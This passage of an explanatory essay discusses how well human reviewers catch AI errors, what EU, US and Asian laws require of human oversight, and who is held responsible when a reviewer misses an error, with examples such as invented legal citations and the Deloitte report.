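Staff may see planted errors as a trap. Telling them that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones, seems fairest. If managers rank doctors by catch rate alone, doctors can improve their rank most easily by rejecting more drafts, so managers also need to score how often doctors reject sound drafts. A separate test session avoids deceiving anyone during real work, but doctors who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

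The clinic also has to be willing to act on a bad result. Suppose the model gets 4% of drafts wrong, and the doctors catch 30% of those errors but spoil 5% of the correct drafts. In every 1,000 drafts, they correct 12 and spoil 48. Unless the errors they catch are more than four times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the clinic should stop asking them to review every draft until it finds a better way to review them.

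## What does the law require of human review?

A clinic may want to stop having doctors review AI drafts if it finds that they make more drafts worse than better. Whether it can stop the reviews depends on local law, including older rules about who may sign a prescription. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. As of December 2026, most of its oversight duties haven't taken effect.

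### What the EU asks of developers and deployers

The Act's main oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the developer of such a system is the "provider", even if another company trained the model. If a software firm builds a drafting tool on another company's model and sells it to clinics, the firm is the provider and each clinic is a deployer.

Article 14 tells providers how to design the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the overseer must be able to do five things:

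| What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the antibiotic clinic |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot when it behaves oddly | The doctor knows that the model sometimes overlooks kidney disease |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a draft because it reads well |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "standard dose" assumes healthy kidneys |
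| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can change the dose |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | A nurse can stop automatic renewals |

These requirements all apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The one on automation bias looks the weakest, because the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that being aware of a bias doesn't remove it.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the second check disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

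Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A clinic that tells a doctor to check every draft but allows her ten seconds for each would struggle to show that it gives her the necessary support.

Deployers must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant. If the clinic's own software never passes the kidney result to the model, the clinic may be in breach even if the doctor reads the model's output carefully. Other duties include monitoring the system, suspending it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keeping its logs for at least six months.

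Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum false override rate. The logs might help a clinic calculate both rates, but Article 26 doesn't require it to.

### Which duties apply now?

Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A week before that, the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. With the general start date from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the timetable looks like this:

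| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first banned uses of AI, and a duty to improve staff's understanding of AI (weakened in July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most rules that have no date of their own, including several on disclosing the use of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
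| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, no hospital or bank in the EU has to comply with Article 14 or 26. The closest duty that does apply is on staff training. Until July, organisations had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

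The clinic's drafting tool would probably count as a medical device, so the oversight duties for it would start in August 2028. Article 14 might not apply in full even then, because the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to say which.

Many older systems will also be exempt. If a private company starts using a hiring system that is on the market in November 2027, neither article will apply unless the design later changes significantly. Developers often replace generative models, so the articles' coverage may depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

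Under Article 50, which is already in force, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must normally disclose that it is AI-generated. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

The bans that took effect in December 2026 mainly concern the AI system rather than its human reviewers. A provider can break them without intending the system for abuse if abusive images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs.

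### Why much everyday use falls outside the rules

Most people who use a chatbot at work will never be overseers in the Act's sense. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use or is part of certain regulated products. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. Writing a marketing email, code or a referee's report on a scientific paper would usually fall outside them.

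Some systems in a listed area don't count as high-risk, because they do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. An employer's program that sorts job applications by date might be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not be. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so the boundary is still being worked out.

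The woman who asks a chatbot about her sore knee falls outside the rules for two reasons. The company offers the chatbot as a general assistant, not as a medical device. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Fining her for failing to supervise her own chatbot would make little sense, but the exemption means that the Act's oversight rules protect her least where nobody else checks the answer.

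A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then usually help with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the company to meet Article 14 on its own.

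### When does a person's involvement count?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies to many decisions that the AI Act doesn't yet reach. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical example. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

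Because of the word "solely", a bank could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that European regulators have tried to prevent this. Their guidance is that a person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

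Some of the guidance also treats constant agreement with the model as a sign that no person is really deciding. This can make decisions worse if it pushes reviewers to override the model more often than it is wrong. Suppose a bank's model gets 30 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A perfect reviewer would override only those 30, or 3%. If the bank told her to override 10% to prove that she was involved, at least 70 of her 100 overrides would reverse correct decisions.

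The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides. The test is how much the score influences the result, rather than whether a person is involved somewhere in the process. The Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

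California's test is more explicit. Its privacy regulations give people rights when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions, such as lending or hiring. Human involvement exempts a decision from these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

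This test is much harder to pass by just clicking "confirm", but it still assesses what the reviewer knows and does, not the quality of her decisions. A diligent loan officer could pass even if her changes introduced more errors than they corrected.

### From Seoul to Salt Lake City

Several Asian governments are also writing human judgment into their rules. World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article, gives a brief survey:

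| Country | Status | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | The AI Basic Act places safety and transparency duties on operators of "high-impact" AI |
| Singapore | Proposed; consultation closed | The financial regulator's guidelines would make boards and senior managers answerable for AI used in lending, risk and fraud |
| Malaysia | Proposed | People would have a right to review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine |
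| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | The law bans obstructing or disabling the means by which people oversee AI |

South Korea's law, like the EU's, singles out high-impact uses, and its duties include human supervision. Singapore's proposal focuses more on the people who choose and fund the system. That seems sensible, since a loan officer can't give herself more time or a better screen. Malaysia's proposal helps people who know that a decision has harmed them and are able to ask for a review, but not those who never learn that a model influenced the decision.

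The World Economic Forum article calls the contrast with Australia and New Zealand, which have lighter rules, a "natural experiment", but it doesn't compare results, and the countries differ in many other ways. It also suggests that a Vietnamese organisation might break the law by letting its staff's judgment weaken, though this interprets a ban on obstruction very broadly.

Utah is trying a different approach, in which physicians review less as experience accumulates. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a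 wrong choice can do.

The staged approach has an advantage over a permanent requirement because the state can stop paying for review that finds nothing. But if the physician found no errors among 100 patients, and would have noticed any that were there, the state could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%. If the physician catches only 60% of errors, the limits rise to about 5% and 1%. These limits may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill.

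The number of patients is also a weak reason to loosen review unless the results are considered too. A sound version of the scheme would set in advance the number and kind of errors that would return it to the previous stage.

### Does the law assume something false?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most such laws rest on a mistake, because people can't reliably do what any of these three approaches requires.

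Much of his evidence comes from policing and courts. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Discretion therefore gave the judges a chance to add bias as well as remove it.

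Green's second argument is that human oversight makes bad systems easier to defend. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. If staff can't correct the algorithm's errors, their review reassures the public without protecting anyone. It also shifts responsibility towards frontline staff, as the next section discusses.

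He finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, a criminal risk score, in his sentencing. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld his sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it changes some sentences, and the court needed to know whether those changes were good ones.

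The first argument goes further than the evidence now supports. Doctors and other reviewers catch some of a model's errors, and in some studies they correct more outputs than they spoil. Green mentions an American child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence comes from systems that produced a score or a match, not from generative AI. A fairer claim is that nobody can assume review works without testing it. This still supports his second argument, because a law that accepts untested review as a safeguard can make a bad system look safe.

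### Prove it before using it

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to earn permission to use an algorithm. The first question is whether anyone should use the system for the proposed purpose at all. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be banned no matter how accurate the technology becomes.

For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that its help improves their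 decisions.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test how well they perform together. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

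Green's proposal to require a trial of human oversight would fill the main gap in Article 14, which says that people must be able to oversee a system effectively but doesn't require a test with the people who will do it. The trial could use the previous section's methods, such as planting known errors. Laboratory results may not last, so Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm.

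Under his default, people keep deciding alone if an agency can't prove that an algorithm helps, but nobody has to prove that those people decide well. He acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, so a long approval process could keep a worse method in place. Comparing the algorithm, the staff and the two together would be fairer than testing only the algorithm.

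### What is the person there for?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what she is supposed to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* identifies nine possible roles, and one person can have several:

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, adapts general advice to the case, or counteracts bias |
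| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person it affects |
| Accountability | Answers for the result |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has done something, or represents human values |
| Friction | Slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system |

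The clinic's doctor mainly has a corrective role, so her catch rate and false override rate matter a great deal. The nurse who can stop automatic renewals has a resilience role, and the clinic could test her with a simulated failure. A welfare officer who explains to a man why he has lost his benefit may correct very few errors, but the man may still value being able to speak to her.

Because these roles are distinct, Green's evidence that reviewers catch few errors counts heavily against the corrective role but shows little about dignity or explanation. For the same reason, an agency can't answer a complaint about wrong decisions by pointing out that people like to deal with a person. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its powers to override and stop a system mostly serve correction and resilience, which should be judged by performance.

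Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machine, not just place a person inside it. They write that "humans aren't a regulatory or design patch" for problems with how the system is built. Article 26 partly follows this approach by requiring training and support.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find another confusion in these laws. They separate control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which reviews what happened or sets policy. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. By this definition, a doctor who must approve each draft exercises control, while the pharmacist who studies three months of errors exercises oversight. Baum and Laux, as described earlier, instead use "oversight" for correction from outside, but Manheim and Homewood's distinction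 makes it easier to ask when a person can step in.

Article 14's heading, "human oversight", also covers control, such as the stop button, which doesn't help if the harm happens before anyone can react. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that people can meaningfully oversee an AI's changes to complex code in real time, since even the people who work on such code often can't predict what a change will do. They conclude that for some systems no existing kind of supervision is good enough.

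They propose that organisations document which risks each method of supervision addresses, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Where no better measure exists, they suggest estimating the share of errors prevented by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the clinic's doctors review 80% of drafts, notice 60% of the errors in them and fix 90% of those in time, they prevent about 43% of errors. The measure is simple and shows at which stage errors get through, but it doesn't count errors that the doctors introduce into correct drafts.

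### The regulators' case

The best defence of the EU's approach is that Article 14 is one requirement among several and was never meant to make a bad system acceptable. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet accuracy standards. Under the article, oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after the other requirements have been met. The Act also bans some uses outright, so it has at least a few of the limits that Green wants.

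Regulators can also point to cases where review works. The World Economic Forum article cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten overrides. Of roughly 640 overrides, about 570 were improvements and 70 were mistakes. These figures leave out scans where the radiologist and the tool agreed on a wrong answer, so they can't be used to calculate the share of the tool's errors that radiologists caught. Still, the overrides corrected far more errors than they introduced, a benefit that a rule based only on Green's examples would not take into account.

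A law covering both border control and insulin pumps can't easily set one catch rate for everything, so detailed standards and guidance are supposed to provide the specifics. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. McClune (2026) is therefore a little unfair to complain, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce human oversight. Still, the EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late, so companies are right that important details are missing.

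Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable and asks how institutions could still make oversight trustworthy. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows ideas from democracies, which don't assume that officials will be wise or honest. His six principles are that overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, be accountable and open to legal challenge, and work transparently. At the clinic, two doctors might decide the difficult cases together, and a patient could ask for their reasons and appeal.

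These proposals come from political theory, not from trials of AI oversight, and some could have side effects. If doctors have to write a justification only when they reject a draft, they may reject fewer, as Beck's workers did when they had to type a correction. The clinic could avoid this by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals. Collective decisions take more time, so the clinic would have to save them for cases where an error would be serious.

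Despite their differences, Laux and Green both want the institution to take responsibility for whether oversight works. The EU could move in that direction without changing Article 14, because the Act already requires the Commission to write guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply. The Commission could state there that a provider shows people can "effectively" oversee its system by testing it with the kind of people who will do the job, and by reporting both the errors they caught and the correct outputs they wrongly overrode.

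## Who is held responsible when a reviewer misses an error?

Even a reviewer who does well on planted errors will miss some real ones. If a missed error hurts a patient, the doctor's name is on the prescription, but the people who designed her screen and set her workload are harder to identify. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

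### Blaming the nearest person

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots did make a mistake, one that pilots learn to correct. But the controls didn't let either of them feel what the other was doing. At one point the stall warning stopped because the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid. The warning then sounded again whenever they began to correct the angle. Airbus knew that these airspeed sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators described several causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

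Elish studied public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often such blame is misplaced. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it hadn't delivered the dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

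The antibiotic clinic could easily turn its doctor into a crumple zone. Suppose it allows her one minute per draft, but finding the kidney result in a separate record takes two more. Doing that for 100 drafts a day would add over three hours to her work. She signs without looking up the result, and a patient gets too high a dose. The clinic's log shows that a qualified doctor approved the prescription, but not that she had no time to check it properly.

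A welfare caseworker who signs a recommendation to stop someone's benefit can be in the same position. Austria's employment service called its algorithm a mere "second opinion", so a wrong decision could look like the fault of the official who had accepted it. Green says that human oversight policies shift responsibility towards frontline staff in this way.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Blaming the signatory should work relatively well for court filings, because a lawyer usually chooses whether to use a model and can look up a case in minutes. If the threat of penalties doesn't get lawyers to check their citations, penalties are even less likely to help a hurried doctor find a result that isn't on her screen.

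The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca (2023). A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the brief without checking it. At least six of the decisions it cited didn't exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers supplied copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

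Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, lists such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

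Of those 587 entries, 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The largest sum is $110,204. These figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. One federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case can also punish a client who never saw the citations.

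Courts often take account of what a lawyer does after someone spots the error. A Colorado lawyer who noticed his fake citations before a hearing said nothing to the court and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with most of the suspension stayed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge found that he too had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on his two colleagues. A court can therefore hold a signatory responsible and still recognise how little control he had.

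Large firms and judges have made the same mistake. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline, and colleagues at the international firm K&L Gates put its contents into a brief without checking them. The court's special master ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to penalise any individual. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. The judges told him that an intern had used AI in one case and a law clerk in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

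A modest fine is a weak deterrent if courts rarely impose it. Suppose a court has a one-in-ten chance of noticing an invented citation and ruling on it. If 27% of those rulings require the lawyer to pay $3,000, the lawyer's expected loss is about $80. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, or $500 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour. A few very large penalties raise the expected loss, but embarrassment and the threat to a career probably matter more.

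### Have the penalties worked?

The publicity around Mata didn't stop the problem from growing. Vaquill found only 18 American entries involving lawyers for 2023 and 2024 combined, but 207 for 2025 and another 361 for the first nine and a half months of 2026. But these figures can't tell us whether lawyers became more or less careful, because the number of recorded cases is roughly

N × q × d

where N is the number of filings that people draft with AI, q is the share that contain invented material, and d is the share of those that a court notices and discusses. If N doubles and d rises by half, the count triples even if q stays the same.

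N has almost certainly risen. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) questions whether better detection explains the rise in cases, since people haven't found many from earlier years. One reason they haven't is that Charlotin counts court decisions, and a fake citation that nobody noticed in 2023 didn't lead to one.

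The count has recently fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but the latest figures are incomplete. If the drop is real, and use and detection were still rising, q must have fallen by more than the 19% drop in cases. However, many cases are added late. The 2026 cases add up to 1,390 so far, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but the whole database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have added about 250 of the older cases since then. Only 86 late additions would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's current total.

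Some errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose correction of a brief removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left its false accounts of the cases in place.

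If the fall is real, penalties may not be the cause. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. An earlier experiment, reported in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), found less steady progress after giving eight versions of ChatGPT 92 requests for legal documents. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the 1.2% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.6% rate. The experiment didn't cover the newer models that lawyers now have.

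Another study searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before generative AI. That baseline could hide a real increase, because if people had drafted 5% of filings with GPT-5.1 and checked nothing, invented citations would have raised the defect rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. Sobel and colleagues conclude that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or a machine produced it.

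A better test of penalties would check every citation in a random sample of filings, then compare courts that adopted heavy penalties early with similar courts that didn't. It would also need to separate lawyers from people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose and often can't afford a legal database.

### When an organisation pays

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of the roughly A$440,000 that Australia's employment department had paid it for a report. The report reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a judge. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

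Deloitte's staff wrote the report with the model's help, and whoever reviewed it inside the firm missed the errors. The department then accepted and published it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she hadn't written. The department was relying on the report to judge whether its penalties were sound, so jobseekers also had a stake in it. The department said, however, the corrections left the recommendations unchanged.

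Deloitte could have checked the references more easily than anyone else, and it had chosen the tool, the staff and the deadline. It was therefore sensible to make the firm pay, and nobody had to decide which employee was most at fault. But Deloitte repaid only the final instalment, and the refund doesn't show whether the firm improved its checks.

An organisation can also be held responsible when no one reviewed the output. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a grieving customer about a refund policy that didn't exist (*Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, 2026). The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

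### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. At the antibiotic clinic, who that is depends on the error. If the kidney result is missing from the screen, the doctor needs two extra minutes per draft to find it, or more than 800 hours a year, while a programmer might add it to the screen in two days. If the result is already beside the dose, the doctor can catch the mistake in seconds. If the model regularly fails to use results it has received, one correction by the developer could help every clinic that uses the model.

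People who can see patterns across many cases should also share responsibility. Suppose a fault affects one draft in 5,000. A doctor who reviews 100 drafts a day will see it about once every ten working weeks, and may think each case is a one-off. Across 1,000 clinics that each review as many, it occurs about 20 times a day. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers because they can track changes in how often a system reports a condition, or in its results for particular groups of patients. A developer can do this only if clinics send it the necessary data.

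| Who bears the cost | Errors they can prevent cheaply | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Errors she has the time and information to check | One case at a time | She may take the blame for faults she couldn't find |
| Deployer | Missing data, poor screens and excessive workloads | Every case in the organisation | It may pass the blame to staff, and it can't repair the model |
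| Developer | Faults that affect many deployers | Patterns across customers, if they report errors | It may not know how each customer uses the model |
| All three | Any of these, if each has a defined duty | Most, if they share records | Each may leave the work to the others |

If an organization disciplines a reviewer only for the errors she misses, she can protect herself by rejecting more drafts, good or bad. Ranking doctors by catch rate alone has the same side effect. Penalties are more useful where extra effort helps people tell whether an output is correct, as it does when a lawyer looks up a citation.

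Even for citations, other people could share the work. The developer of a legal drafting tool could check that each case exists before a lawyer sees the draft. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an AI agent built on GPT-5 caught 83% of planted citation errors, but its overall score implies that about half of its warnings were false alarms. It was good at finding nonexistent cases but caught only 18% of wrong page references. Such a tool would help a lawyer with the tedious checking, but she would still have to read the cases.

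The legal profession already divides the duty to some extent. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, while under the American Bar Association's guidance, as quoted by Vaquill, managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on generative AI. Some judges also want help from the other side, and UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a court that urged all parties to flag citation errors. This makes errors more likely to be caught, but the opposing client pays for checking that the first lawyer should have done.

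### One name or several?

Keeping a named person answerable gives that person a reason to ask awkward questions before anything goes wrong, and gives an injured patient someone to approach without first working out which of three organisations was at fault. Elish criticises how people assign blame, but accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

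Sharing responsibility can mean that nobody is held responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the Therac-25 that it was hard to say which of them was responsible, even though the machine was clearly defective. At the clinic, the doctor could blame the screen, the manager could blame the software firm, and the firm could blame the company that trained the model.

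But the person who answers for the system doesn't have to be the one who signed the draft. Compensating the patient, explaining what went wrong and facing discipline are separate burdens. The clinic could compensate the patient straight away and recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. A named manager with power over the software and staffing could investigate and explain the failure. The doctor would face discipline only for an error she had the time, information and authority to correct.

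This arrangement would keep the doctor's incentive to read the drafts and give the manager a reason to make that possible. It would work only if the clinic kept records that included how long she had for each draft and what her screen showed. If she reported the missing kidney result in March and a patient received the wrong dose in June, the manager would have to explain why nobody had fixed the screen.
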